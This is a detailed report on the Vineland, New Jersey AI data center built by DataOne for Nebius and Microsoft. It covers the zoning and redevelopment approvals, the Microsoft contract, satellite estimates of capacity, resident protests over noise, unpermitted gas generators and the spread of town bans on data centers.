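# The Vineland AI data center in New Jersey and the town bans on data centers, 2023 to December 2026

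## The project, the companies and how New Jersey towns control land use

The Vineland AI data center is a computing facility of about 300 megawatts (MW) in Vineland, a city in southern New Jersey about 40 miles from Philadelphia. DataOne, a company with French founders, owns it and has been building it since 2025 at the corner of South Lincoln and Sheridan Avenues. The site covers about 107 acres, according to *DataOne*, an entry in Baxtel's industry directory. Houses stand a few hundred feet away, and commercial farmland is nearby. A second company, Nebius, installs AI chips in the building and sells their computing capacity to Microsoft.

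Floodlight reported in *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* (2026) that the Vineland AI data center is the largest planned in New Jersey, and that its developer, DataOne, is the first in the state to try to build its own power plant. In August 2026 the newsroom filmed dozens of gas generators running at the site without permits. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) fined DataOne $1.07 million the next month. By then, people in other towns saw Vineland as a warning. Pinelands Alliance, which campaigns to protect the forests and groundwater of southern New Jersey, called Vineland "the canary in the coal mine" in *Data Centers Invading NJ Through Redevelopment Loophole* (2026). The group counted 110 municipalities, nearly a fifth of the state's 564, that had banned data centers by October 20. The law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck thinks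 the outcome in Vineland and other contested places may help shape the rules for data centers throughout the state.

A data center houses servers, the computers that store data and run internet services. In an AI data center, most servers carry graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel and use a lot of electricity. Companies use them to train AI models and then to answer users' requests. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and company statements. It puts the first building in Vineland at 50 MW of IT power (the electricity for the computers alone) and its computing power at the equivalent of about 57,000 Nvidia H100 chips (Epoch AI, 2026). That is nearly 900 watts for each H100's worth of computing power.

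Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, and chips that overheat slow down or fail. A data center needs pumps, chillers and fans to remove the heat, and these also use power. Epoch AI assumes that the whole building draws 1.4 MW for every 1 MW that reaches the computers, so 50 MW of computing would require 70 MW in total. DataOne's attorney told the city in 2025 that the company's design uses a closed loop of chilled water to take heat from metal plates on the chips. Under the August 2026 plan, more than 400 fans would cool the system, with a water mist on very hot days, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center makes case for on-site power generation during 6-hour hearing*.

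### The companies

DataOne's chief executive, Charles-Antoine Beyney, said in a statement published by Data Center Dynamics that the company emerged from an earlier one called BSO. He founded the American branch only in 2025. DataOne is the company that goes before the city's planning board, applies for permits and pays any fines. It bought the land in a private sale, and Beyney declined to give The Philadelphia Inquirer the details (*A massive and controversial AI data center is under construction*).

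Northeast Precast, a Vineland manufacturer of concrete parts that crews assemble on site, leads the construction. In March 2025, DataOne announced that the manufacturer had also taken a minority share in DataOne USA (DataOne, 2025). Beyney's business depends on this building method, which he hopes will cut construction from a year to a few months, he told CRN in *DataOne Cements Speedy Data Center Build With Precast Concrete Forms*. Data Center Dynamics reported that before the partnership, John Ruga, the head of Northeast Precast, was already developing an industrial park in the area through another company, NEP Real Estate, and that NEP proposed a data center there before it had anyone to use it.

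Nebius, an Amsterdam company formerly known as Yandex N.V., is the tenant. Nebius says that DataOne owns and operates the building but has it built to Nebius's design. Nebius installs and runs the servers and GPUs. It has committed to the site for ten years, according to *Nebius Vineland*, a project profile by the energy analytics firm Cleanview. Microsoft is the customer. Journalists often call the data center "Microsoft-backed". Much of the money does come from Microsoft, but Microsoft neither owns nor runs the building.

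### The Microsoft contract

Nebius signed a contract with Microsoft on September 8, 2025, and reported the main terms in its *Form 6-K* (2025), a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission dated the same day. Microsoft gets the use of dedicated GPUs in Vineland for five years. Nebius is to deliver them in batches during 2025 and 2026. If it delivers them all and keeps them available, the contract is worth about $17.4 billion through 2031. Microsoft may order more, which would raise the total to about $19.4 billion. Microsoft may also cancel a batch if Nebius misses the delivery date, still hasn't delivered when a grace period ends and has no other capacity to offer. The contract was to take effect only once Nebius confirmed that it had secured any further financing it needed.

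Nebius gave more detail in its annual report of April 30, 2026. Microsoft has committed about $17.39 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026). About $6.96 billion of this, or 40 percent, is in upfront payments, and Nebius will bill the rest monthly through October 2031. Cleanview writes as if Microsoft had already paid the upfront part, but The Energy Mag is more cautious. The accounts support the more cautious reading, because the payments depend on delivery and Nebius held only about $1.58 billion at the end of 2025 in payments from all customers for services it had not yet delivered.

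Nebius reported that it delivered the first tranche in November 2025 and the second in February 2026. According to Cleanview, the *Financial Times* published an analysis in March 2026 by SynMax, a firm that studies thermal images, which found no heat coming from the data center. Nebius told the *Financial Times* that it had delivered every tranche on time. Epoch AI estimates that the first building began operating around early 2026, and found its cooling equipment in place in an image from April.

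These sums are for computing capacity that Microsoft is buying over five years, not for the building. Nebius has to cover its own expenses from that income, including the chips. It planned to pay for the equipment partly with cash from the contract and partly with debt secured against the contract. Press reports often confuse the contract's value with the cost of the building. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft-backed AI data center faces backlash over 62 unpermitted gas turbines* went on to call the site a "$19.4B facility", a figure that is the value of the contract and includes extra services Microsoft may never order. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the first 50 MW at $1.9 billion.

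### How large the project is

Sources give three figures for the floor area, which come from different versions of the plan. The largest, 2.6 million square feet, comes from NEP's June 2024 application to build 2,647,628 square feet of data centers, along with offices and a parking garage, according to the Vineland Planning Board's *Agenda Special Planning Board* (2024). The radio station New Jersey 101.5 was still using that figure in 2026, after the developers had replaced the plan.

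The figure of 2.4 million square feet may come from either of two plans. Data Center Dynamics gave it as the total for the six buildings that NEP first had in mind. It also matches the June 2025 plan for two buildings of 1.26 million and 1.16 million square feet. For that plan, Vineland Planning Board's *Planning Board Minutes* (2025) lists 2,547,754 square feet of data center space and 3,129,726 for the whole facility. The secretary wrote in one sentence that the space had slightly increased and in the next that it had slightly decreased.

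The smallest figure, under 718,000 square feet, is for the current plan. It is accurate but covers only the rooms for the computers, with 129,622 square feet in the first building and 587,980 in its two-story expansion, for a total of 717,602. Vineland Planning Board's *Special Meeting Planning Board Agenda* (2026) lists everything else separately, including the areas for fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas without burning it.

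| Part of the August 2026 plan | Square feet, counting every level |
|---|---|
| Data center building and expansion | 717,602 |
| Fuel cell areas | 916,778 |
| "Megabay" structures | 161,896 |
| Chiller building | 92,466 |
| Liquefied natural gas tank and water treatment plant | 15,410 |
| Total | 1,904,152 |

The power equipment would therefore take up more space than the computers. Some of the fuel cells would stand on open ground or platforms, so the total is not comparable with the floor area of an ordinary building. Still, describing the project as "cut" from 2.4 million square feet to 718,000 exaggerates how much it has shrunk.

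Nebius (2025) announced a "design capacity of up to 300 MW" without explaining whether it meant the computers or the whole site. Cleanview takes it to be IT power, but it seems more likely to be roughly what the whole site will draw. At Epoch AI's ratio, 300 MW of IT power would require about 420 MW in all, but the fuel cells would have an installed capacity of only 328 MW, of which the supplier guarantees about 250 MW.

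The 350 MW figure appeared in early 2026 in Pinelands Alliance's *A Town Hall Too Late* (2026) and WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center as concerns mount*. Neither explains why it differs from the 300 MW figure, but DataOne's plan at the time suggests a reason. The company intended to install 32 gas engines, five of them as backup, and to generate 85 percent of its electricity itself. At 11.2 MW each, the 27 working engines would have produced about 302 MW, or 86 percent of 350 MW. So 350 MW may have been the total including grid power, and 300 MW the part DataOne would generate. After the company dropped the engines, WHYY returned to the 300 MW figure. Both figures are for planned capacity. In July 2026, Epoch AI still put the working capacity at 50 MW of IT power.

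### Zoning, site plans and redevelopment areas

New Jersey leaves most decisions about land use to its municipalities. Under the state's Municipal Land Use Law, an elected council adopts a zoning ordinance, which divides the town into districts and lists what owners may do in each, known as the permitted uses. An owner who wants to do something else needs a variance, an exception for that one property, and has to argue for it at a public hearing. Vineland's zoning board granted variances for the future data center site in 2012 and 2013, when ideas for the site included an arena, a hotel and a waterpark.

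For a permitted use, a developer still needs site plan approval. The planning board checks the layout against the town's rules for things like drainage, parking, fences and trees, and it can waive some of the design standards. It does not decide whether the town wants that kind of business, and it has little room to refuse a plan that meets the rules. This explains much of what happened in Vineland. In June 2025 the board unanimously approved the two-building plan at a meeting that lasted about an hour, with waivers for sidewalks and for the shape of the stormwater basins. In August 2026 it approved the current plan by 8 to 1, after dozens of residents had asked it to reject the plan. Members in the majority argued that zoning permitted the project and that no variance was needed, according to WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan*. The city issues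 construction permits separately and can order a developer to stop work. It did so that same month for parts of the site, WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center* reported.

A council can also change the rules for one area at a time. It declares the area in need of redevelopment or rehabilitation and adopts a redevelopment plan, which works as an overlay on the zoning map and may allow uses that the ordinary zoning forbids. The Vineland site lies in such an area. Pinelands Alliance calls this a loophole because neighbors within 200 feet receive no individual notice when the council adopts or amends the plan, although the vote is public. They receive notice only when a developer later applies for a specific project, and by then the use of the land is already settled. The group says the only notice of an earlier redevelopment plan in Monroe Township was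 a newspaper advertisement that cost $64.64. The Alliance is a party to the dispute and wants regional bodies to have more say. One of these, the Pinelands Commission, can reject zoning changes inside the protected Pinelands region, but Vineland is outside its territory.

### Bans, moratoriums and air permits

A town can use the same zoning power to ban data centers. The council passes an ordinance that prohibits them in all or part of the town, and the ban lasts until a later council repeals it or a court strikes it down. A ban generally does not undo approvals that a developer already holds, and it does not apply outside the town. A moratorium is a temporary halt to new approvals or construction. New Jersey towns can rarely use one, because the Municipal Land Use Law lets them suspend development applications only when a health professional finds an imminent danger to residents, and then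 for six months at most. This limit does not bind the state, because the legislature can change the law. Pinelands Alliance has therefore asked councils for bans and the governor for a three-year statewide moratorium.

Towns do not control air pollution, so the planning board's vote does not replace any air permit or operating certificate the project needs. The DEP issues air permits, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency told Floodlight that state regulators are responsible for those at DataOne. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the federal agency, told Floodlight that DataOne needed a final permit before it even brought generators onto the site. Casandia Bellevue, an attorney with the environmental law group Earthjustice, told WHYY that she believed the fuel cell plan required both a permit before construction and a certificate to operate.

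Large polluters must go through Title V, a stricter federal process with public hearings and federal oversight. Cleanview estimates that this could add one or two years. A 2020 state law also lets the DEP refuse permits for new facilities in an "overburdened community", where at least 35 percent of households have low incomes or at least 40 percent of residents belong to minorities. Cleanview treats all of Vineland as overburdened. According to Pinelands Alliance, about half of the city's people live in overburdened census tracts, but DataOne's lots are just outside them.

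## 2023 to 2025: how the Vineland site was approved and built

Companies dug sand on the Vineland site from the 1920s, most actively between the 1960s and the 1990s, according to Pinelands Alliance. The city began planning for the site's next use in October 2015, when the council asked the planning board to study eight lots in the area. According to the Vineland Planning Board's minutes for August 2023, the board held a public hearing that December and found that four of the lots met the state's test for an area in need of redevelopment. The City of Vineland's *Ordinance Adopting the Energy and Minerals Condemnation Redevelopment Plan* (2017) applied new zoning rules to those four lots. "Condemnation" in the title means the city could force owners to sell.

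Some of the land passed through a county agency, the Cumberland County Improvement Authority. In 2016 the city agreed to work with the authority on buying and redeveloping property in and around the area. The City of Vineland's *Resolution Authorizing the Execution of a Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2018) and *Ordinance Authorizing the Transfer of Certain Real Estate* (2018) dealt with the transfer of two lots to the authority. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that opposes the data center, says the county sold the land to John Ruga, the head of Northeast Precast. The council had also authorized a redevelopment agreement with Ruga's company NEP Real Estate. The City of Vineland's *Resolution Authorizing the Execution of the First Amendment to the Redevelopment Agreement* (2020) amended that agreement.

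The city also planned to sell a smaller piece directly to NEP. The City of Vineland's *An Ordinance Authorizing Pursuant to Local Lands and Buildings Law* (2022) set a price of $55,000 an acre for about 5.8 acres, when the city was selling other industrial land for $50,000 an acre. Part of the city's lot later became part of Lot 35.01, one of the two lots the data center occupies.

### The golf course and the 2023 rezoning

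Ruga's company first wanted to build a golf course, and the council changed the redevelopment plan at the company's request in October 2020. The City of Vineland's *Ordinance Amending Ordinance 2017-73* (2020) allowed a nine-hole course, a clubhouse with a restaurant and cigar lounge, a driving range, a gun range and a soccer field. The city's planner noted at the time that Lot 35.01 was in an industrial-business zone.

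The course was called Silica Sands. Aerial images published by Pinelands Alliance show a public golf course on the site in 2023 and a data center there in 2025. Silica Sands is easy to confuse with Trout National, a nearby private course that Ruga developed with the baseball player Mike Trout. Trout National is also on a former sand mine, John Russo reported in the Press of Atlantic City. In November 2022 the Vineland Planning Board backed new zone lines that put the golf land in woodland and farming zones and kept NEP's other land industrial, according to the board's minutes.

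On August 9, 2023, NEP asked the planning board to enlarge the redevelopment area and allow more uses in it. Michael Fralinger, NEP's attorney, described restaurants and family recreation at the corner of Lincoln and Sheridan Avenues, conference centers, light industry and a nine-hole course for the public. The Vineland Planning Board's minutes list 11 additional uses, among them paintball manufacturing, solar panel manufacturing, a distillery and an arcade, but the list does not include data centers.

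The enlargement took in land that the board had turned down in 2015. NEP's planner, Tiffany Morrissey, testified that only two of the four original grounds for redevelopment still applied to the larger area: part of the land was in a state enterprise zone, and the state had marked the whole area for growth. An attorney for one neighbor described Sheridan Avenue as residential and agricultural. Two residents asked about drainage, wetlands and flooding, and Morrissey replied that any development would still need a site plan and DEP approval. The board voted 5 to 0 to recommend the changes, and the council adopted them as Ordinance 2023-51.

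This was the council's main part in the approval, and it came before NEP had publicly proposed a data center. Nothing in the minutes suggests that NEP already had one in mind. But the amended plan kept the industrial zoning, which is probably why the board later treated the data center as a permitted use.

### The site plans of 2024 and 2025

NEP brought its data center plan to a special meeting of the Vineland Planning Board on June 26, 2024. The agenda lists the plan as "NEP Real Estate – Data Center", gives its size and location, and sets aside time for public comment. The Sierra Club describes six buildings of 220,000 square feet each. Their total of 1.32 million square feet is half the area in the application, so the buildings presumably had two floors. NEP planned to build them in four phases over 12 years.

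The planning board approved the site plan and adopted the formal resolution on August 8, although The Philadelphia Inquirer later reported that the city council had approved the data center. When the board voted, NEP still had no tenant and no final design for the stormwater system. According to the Sierra Club, Vineland's water utility did an initial study in 2024 and asked for a ten-year engineering study of water use. The club said in early 2026 that nobody had yet shown such a study to the public.

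The approval required NEP to combine the two lots before it received building permits. In February 2025 NEP asked to move the deadline to before the city issued a certificate of occupancy, which allows people to use the finished building. The Vineland Planning Board agreed 8 to 0, and its minutes record no discussion. The change removed one obstacle to an early start. Construction began in early 2025, according to the Sierra Club.

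DataOne bought the land from another company in a private deal that needed no public vote. Ruga told Bisnow (*High-End Golf Course, Controversial Data Center Continue Development Wave In Vineland*) that he had turned down several developers who wanted to build distribution centers there, because their trucks would have been worse for the community. The planning records showed the change of ownership in the summer of 2025, when DataOne replaced NEP as the applicant.

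By then the companies had a tenant and had changed the project. On June 26, 2025, a year to the day after the first hearing, Fralinger presented a plan for two large buildings instead of six. The plan added three gas-fired power buildings, which he said would let the project generate more electricity than the whole city used. In the short term, the developer expected to draw about 5 MW from Vineland's substation. Smaller gas generators, which the companies could get sooner, might serve as either the main or the backup supply. Armed guards would watch the site around the clock, behind walls of 8 and 14 feet. The site would employ 70 to 80 people.

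The Vineland Planning Board's minutes describe the first building as already under construction, so crews had started on part of the new layout before the board voted on it. The minutes record no public comment and no questions from board members about noise, air pollution or the power buildings. All five members present voted in favor. The formal resolution, adopted on July 9, required DataOne to plant 36 shade trees along nearby avenues.

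### Chips, engines and contracts in 2025

The business deals moved faster than the permits. DataOne and Nebius announced their Vineland partnership in March 2025, the same month that Northeast Precast took its minority share. The local outlet South Jersey Media's *Northeast Precast Partners with European Company To Create AI Data Centers* carried the Northeast Precast announcement. Digitalisation World's *DataOne USA and Northeast Precast forge strategic partnership* reported that a city official welcomed the choice of Vineland and that DataOne aimed to build large AI facilities in 20 weeks. The first building was under construction by June 26 and still unfinished in mid-December, more than 24 weeks later.

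In June 2025 the Norwegian manufacturer Bergen Engines announced an order for 12 gas engines totaling 130 MW, according to Cleanview. Nebius signed its contract with Microsoft in September. By November DataOne had raised the engine order to 36, or about 400 MW, and in December Bergen published photographs of the first four loaded for shipment. DataOne did not yet have an air permit for the engines, and in 2026 it dropped them in favor of fuel cells.

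Nebius's first reported delivery to Microsoft came in November 2025, before the first building was complete. This was possible because the contract divides the capacity into nine batches, and part of a building can open before the rest.

### What satellite images show

Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* uses satellite images and relies partly on a model of cooling equipment, because a site's cooling limits how much computing it can support. Researchers can identify the chillers in an image, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to calculate the power of the computers.

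In Vineland, the images mainly serve to check DataOne's disclosures. The company had said its first phase would be 50 MW. An image from April 2026 shows roughly 30 chillers, which Epoch AI judged enough for that phase. The 50 MW figure is therefore plausible, but it was not independently measured.

The estimate of about 57,000 H100-equivalents describes the data center's computing speed. Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, as a common unit because newer models are several times faster. Epoch AI puts the data center's speed at 1.13 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI work. One H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ of these per second, so the data center is about as fast as 57,000 H100s. Epoch AI thinks Nebius installed B300s, a newer and faster Nvidia chip, so the building probably holds far fewer than 57,000 chips. The estimate covers only 8-bit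 arithmetic and leaves out memory and the speed of connections between chips, which also affect how useful a data center is.

| Date | What Epoch AI reports |
|---|---|
| May 31, 2024 | Land clearing begins for the northern two buildings |
| Mid-December 2025 | First building incomplete; chillers missing for the second half of the 50 MW phase |
| Around early 2026 | First building begins operating, at an estimated cost of $1.9 billion |
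| April 2026 | Roughly 30 chillers in place |
| July 2026 | More chillers on the ground, apparently not connected; estimate stays at 50 MW |

The December entry comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studied satellite images independently. The first date is harder to fit with other evidence. It falls almost four weeks before the planning board's first hearing on the data center, and Pinelands Alliance reports that Silica Sands hosted a chamber of commerce event in October 2024. Crews may have been clearing one part of the property while golfers used another, or the clearing may have had some other purpose, which an image of bare ground would not show.

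These images also cannot show which chips are inside, whether they are running or who is using them. Epoch AI lists Microsoft only as the "likely" user. Electricity is the larger uncertainty. A building with enough chillers for 50 MW of computing needs about 70 MW of power, and the developer had expected to get only about 5 MW from the city's substation at first. Cleanview saw none of the Bergen engines in an image from January 2026. Unless the grid connection had grown, most of the power for a full first phase would have had to come from other generators on the site.

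SynMax's thermal images showed no heat in early 2026, which adds to the doubt about how much was running. Nebius officials said that at least three data rooms were operating, according to the 2026 NJ.com article *This N.J. farming town is fighting back*. Their statement is evidence that the data center had opened, but not that it had reached 50 MW. Epoch AI's latest update is from August 24, 2026, and its newest image is from July.

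### Why residents learned late

The site was a golf course in 2023. The biggest local development news in 2024 was a private golf course nearby that involved Mike Trout and Tiger Woods. The data center received little coverage, according to *How a Data Center Tore Vineland's Public and Government Apart*, a Follow South Jersey news article. Bayly Winder, a congressional candidate who campaigned against the project, reposted the article on his website. The board had approved both versions of the plan by July 30, 2025, when Fine Day Radio published *Large AI Data Center in Vineland Close to Completion*.

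Official notices did little to inform residents. For the August 2023 and June 2025 meetings, the minutes cite notices that the board had posted at City Hall and mailed to the *Daily Journal* the previous December. The December 2024 notice can hardly have described a plan that the companies redrew for Nebius in 2025. People living too far away to receive individual notice had to follow the board's agendas or the local news. Zac Landicini, a research scientist who founded the opposition group Sustain South Jersey, told Follow South Jersey that he was "taken aback" by how little notice people had received.

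City officials reply that the project met all legal requirements and that they had little power to change it. The records support much of this, and the claim that officials hid the project is overstated. The board put the words "data center" on a public agenda in June 2024 and voted at open meetings, and the 2025 plan needed no variance. Landicini himself acknowledged that nobody from the community had objected at the earlier planning board meetings.

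The complaint about how the city examined the project is stronger. In its account of the January 2026 town hall, Pinelands Alliance wrote that it had found no questions about effects on the community in the council and board records it reviewed. The June 2025 minutes record no such questions, even though the board was approving what amounted to a large power plant near houses. DataOne released its environmental impact statement only in February 2026, after the first building was up. At the town hall, Beyney conceded that he should have met residents before construction. He said he had been absorbed in the engineering and had not thought about telling people.

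When Landicini first went to a council meeting, in early November 2025, he was the only person to speak about the data center. Much larger crowds came after the city proposed lending DataOne about $6 million to help pay for construction cranes. The council postponed the vote once, then approved the loan on December 23 after 48 people had spoken. It did so as part of a consent agenda, a list of items that members pass together because they consider them routine. DataOne turned down the loan the next month.

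## January to April 2026: the town hall, the tax exemption and the protests over noise

### The town hall

Beyney first appeared before a large audience in Vineland on January 21, 2026, when DataOne and the city held a town hall at the Landis Theater. More than 100 residents came, according to CBS News' *At town hall on proposed data center in South Jersey*. The organizers told them that it was not a formal public meeting. Beyney's promises at the theater did not bind his company, unlike requirements that a planning board writes into an approval, such as the 36 shade trees Vineland's board had required.

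Beyney answered questions residents had sent in online and then took more from dozens of people at an open microphone. He said his data center would pollute less and use less water than its competitors. "Most of the data centers that are being built today suck, big time," he told the crowd. Pinelands Alliance credited him for staying on stage for three hours but objected that nobody had tested his combination of technologies.

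Several speakers asked what would hold DataOne to its plans. "You've got my word on that," Beyney replied. Yuleza Negron, a resident, told CBS News that this was not enough: "We don't know this guy from a can of paint." Steve Brown, who lives about a mile from the site, said the presentation had eased many of his concerns, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, but he still complained about a rumble that he heard whenever he woke up at 2, 3 or 4 in the morning. Beyney agreed to listen from Brown's house and promised to reduce the noise as soon as possible, and by the end of construction at the latest.

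According to Pinelands Alliance, city leaders only opened the evening with some words about decorum and respect. Mayor Anthony Fanucci left the data center out of his state of the city address, as Follow South Jersey's *Vineland Mayor Celebrates Growth, Announces Future Plans* (2026) reported. When asked why, he said he had talked about it the year before.

### What DataOne offered

DataOne said the data center would create about 200 permanent jobs, not counting construction work, compared with the 70 to 80 the planning board had heard about in June 2025. Neither figure was a commitment, and the higher one may include people who work for Nebius.

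The company also planned a vertical farm, which grows crops indoors in stacked layers, across the street from the data center. Waste heat from the data center would warm the farm, and captured carbon dioxide would feed the plants. DataOne said it would give low-income residents free produce every week and help local farmers extend their growing season. Some people at the town hall pointed out that Cumberland County already has plenty of farms.

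Beyney told WHYY that DataOne had bought most of the homes within a few hundred feet of the site and would house employees in them. Supporters argued that well-paid workers would look for homes nearby and raise property values. Pinelands Alliance reported that the audience did not seem to agree.

DataOne's other main offer was tax revenue. The company said it would become one of Vineland's largest taxpayers, but the council first gave it a five-year tax exemption. Under this kind of agreement, called a PILOT (payment in lieu of taxes), the owner makes a smaller annual payment instead of paying the full property tax on new construction. The city code limits these agreements to five full tax years and puts the payments in the city's general fund (City of Vineland, 2019). Neither the Inquirer nor New Jersey 101.5 reported how much DataOne will pay, so it is hard to say what the exemption costs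 the city.

The date of the vote is also unclear. The Inquirer wrote on January 22 that the council could approve the agreement the following week, while New Jersey 101.5, citing the local outlet Vineland Voice, reported that the council approved it in February. Both may be right, because the code requires an ordinance for such an agreement and New Jersey councils vote on an ordinance twice, first to introduce it and then to adopt it. New Jersey 101.5 added that PILOTs are common in the state and that the council approved a similar one for Mike Trout's golf course at the same meeting.

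The timing weakens the offer. DataOne expected to finish the building in late 2026. If the exemption starts when the building is finished and covers five full tax years, it would last through 2031, when Microsoft's contract also ends. Vineland would start collecting full taxes just as Microsoft, the data center's main customer, became free to leave, although Nebius has committed to the site for longer.

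Critics mostly objected that the promised benefits were unenforceable. Joe Kalucki, who co-owns a farm in nearby Hammonton, asked for clear expectations on local hiring, a minimum number of permanent jobs and community benefits "tied to performance". Pinelands Alliance warned that DataOne could sell the site to an owner who felt no duty to keep Beyney's promises. Zac Landicini of Sustain South Jersey told WHYY that nobody in Vineland needs an AI data center the way they need a water or power utility. Scott Montgomery, who lives half a mile from the site, thought DataOne should pay the property taxes of everyone within about a square mile.

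### From the February council meeting to the March rally

Attendance at council meetings fell after the town hall and rose again on February 24. That night the council considered a resolution to cut each resident's speaking time from five minutes to three. Council President Paul Spinelli said the idea dated from July 2025, but it came up just as more people wanted to speak. Bayly Winder, a Democrat running for Congress, asked whether any officials or their families were profiting from the project. Spinelli said no, and later in the meeting threatened to sue for slander, according to the Follow South Jersey article that Winder for Congress reprinted. He acknowledged he would lose but said the case would cost his opponents money. Spinelli and Fanucci have repeatedly denied having any interest in the project, and the article offers no evidence that they do.

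Winder then organized a rally with Sustain South Jersey and Climate Revolution Action Network (CRAN), a youth-led group that campaigns for town bans. Over 100 people came to Giampietro Park on Saturday, March 21, according to *Over 100 Gather to Oppose Vineland Data Center at Rally*, a local news report that the Winder for Congress campaign reprinted. The Inquirer's April column refers to the same protest.

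Winder used the rally to call for a national moratorium on new data centers. His campaign stood to gain from the issue, and Montgomery complained that people were using the noise "as a platform". Many in the crowd came for their own reasons. Annalisa Franceschini, a 21-year-old who lives near the site, feared for her family's farmland, according to *This N.J. farming town is fighting back*. Michael Atkinson, who grows tulips and sunflowers less than two miles away, worried that emissions would harm them. Beyney told WHYY that such fears were overstated and that an Amazon warehouse would cause a hundred times more disturbance because of its trucks.

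The organizers had timed the rally to come before a vote. The City of Vineland Planning Board's *Notice of Special Meeting* (2026) had scheduled a hearing for Thursday, March 26, on the second phase, which included a gas power plant. DataOne asked for a postponement, which Beyney said would give the company time to explain its plans to the public. By late May the hearing had been postponed a second time.

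Because of the delay, noise was the main issue that spring. Montgomery had posted a video in March of a low hum carrying across the fields behind his house, and it spread widely. A Philadelphia Inquirer columnist visited him on April 1 for *The annoying buzz of our AI future is keeping Vineland awake*. The neighborhood was fairly quiet that afternoon, but Montgomery had recorded the hum that morning.

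### Decibels and the night limit

Decibels measure sound on a logarithmic scale. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much sound power, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. Two identical machines side by side are about 3 decibels louder than one. Sound from a small source loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a machine that measures 56 decibels from half a mile away would measure about 50 from a mile away, if nothing else weakened the sound.

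New Jersey's nighttime noise limit is 50 A-weighted decibels (dBA), a level WHYY compares to a quiet refrigerator. A-weighting counts low-pitched sound for less because human ears are less sensitive to it. At 100 hertz, a typical pitch for a hum, it subtracts about 19 decibels, so a 69-decibel hum counts as only 50 dBA. A low hum can therefore stay within the limit and still be a nuisance. *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances* (Freedman, 2026) reports a similar complaint from residents of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, about a Microsoft data center whose low-level hum is hard to measure.

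Low sounds also travel farther, because air absorbs high-pitched noise over long distances but very little of a hum. A mile away, the hum is most of what remains. Walls and closed windows block less of it than of higher-pitched noise. A 100-hertz sound wave is about 11 feet long, and waves of that length bend easily over a barrier like DataOne's 14-foot wall.

The hum is worse at night, partly because the ground often cools faster than the air above it after sunset, and the warmer layer bends sound back down toward houses. Montgomery pointed out at the rally that there is also less traffic and other background noise to mask the hum. The brain keeps reacting to sound during sleep, and people get used to a constant noise more easily than to one that starts and stops. Montgomery described the Vineland hum as intermittent, lasting for hours at a time and often coming in the middle of the night.

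### What residents heard and what the county found

In the earliest account, Montgomery's son began to complain in the summer of 2025 of a steady noise like helicopters behind the house. *This NJ town's data center fight isn't over. It's already been lost* (Johnson, 2026) describes a family whose new home is a mile from the data center, where a mechanical hum has been shaking their daughter's windows since September, presumably of 2025. Andrew and Stevi Groetsch told Floodlight in August 2026 that they had been complaining since November.

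More residents complained about the noise in the spring. Michael Gentile, a retired construction laborer who lives about half a mile from the data center, compared the sound to an airport and told WHYY that it had kept his wife awake. CBS News reported that Tallis West, who lives off Pennsylvania Avenue, described loud humming around midnight that goes on and off at different times of day.

The Cumberland County Department of Health made several visits to measure the sound. On March 13 it was still trying to confirm the source, according to *Residents raise concerns about humming noise near South Jersey data center* (Corin, 2026). DataOne said in the same report that it was "in full compliance" with the city's noise limits. But according to a lawsuit described in Government Technology's *New Jersey Neighbors Sue Over Humming Noise From Data Center*, the county had inspected the site on March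 10 and issued a notice of violation for noise above 50 decibels between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. The reports do not date the notice, so the county may have issued it after DataOne's statement.

The citation is the strongest evidence that the noise was more than an annoyance, because it came from a public agency with its own instruments. But most of what is known about it comes from the residents' lawyers, and neither they nor the county appears to have published the exact reading. The lawsuit also alleged that levels in the neighborhood can exceed 48 to 60 dBA, according to *Data Centers in the Crosshairs* (2026), an alert from Crowell & Moring, a law firm that defends companies in such cases. At night, 48 dBA would be legal, but 60 dBA would be ten times the permitted sound power.

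### Construction, generators or cooling fans

DataOne blamed the noise on construction and said it would not be a problem once the data center was complete. In their lawsuits, residents blame generators and cooling equipment. Comparing the complaints with what was on the site helps to distinguish between these explanations.

| Period | What residents reported | What was on the site |
|---|---|---|
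| Early 2025 | No known reports of a hum | Construction under way |
| Summer 2025 | A steady noise like helicopters | First gas generators arrive in July |
| September to November 2025 | Shaking windows; constant noise | 16 generators running by October; first computing capacity delivered in November |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | A rumble in the early morning | First building begins operating around the new year, with many chillers missing in mid-December |
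| March 2026 | Widespread complaints; county inspection | At least three data rooms running |
| June 2026 onward | Continued humming; vibration in walls and beds | 62 generators running by June |

The generator figures come from a complaint that residents filed in December 2026. *Families who can't sleep near a New Jersey data center* (TechSpot) and *A New Jersey AI data center disrupts a local neighborhood* (Richards, 2026) summarize the complaint. The state later confirmed the total of 62 when it fined DataOne.

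Construction is the weakest explanation for the hum. Montgomery told Corin, "It's not construction." Crews had been on the site since early 2025, months before the first known report of a hum, and construction seldom makes the same steady sound for hours in the middle of the night. It probably accounts for some of the noise, since WHYY also heard complaints of a whining, metallic sound that people took for building work.

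Cooling fans are a better explanation, but they came too late to account for the first complaints. Nebius did not report delivering any computing capacity until November 2025, and a data center with few working computers has little heat to remove. Fans also need to run least on cold nights, which is when Brown was hearing the rumble in January. They may well have added to the noise as more of the data center came into use.

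The generators match the dates best. They arrived the summer Montgomery's son first heard the noise, and they run at night. If they were all equally loud and equally far from a house, going from 16 generators to 62 would add about 6 decibels, which is clearly noticeable. That fits residents' statements that the noise intensified in early 2026, although nobody has published monthly counts. In August, Floodlight's drone footage showed 45 generators running at once, Common Dreams reported.

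Some early reports blamed different engines for the hum. In the spring, New Jersey 101.5 attributed it to engines powering the site and listed the Bergen units, but Cleanview's January satellite image showed none of those units.

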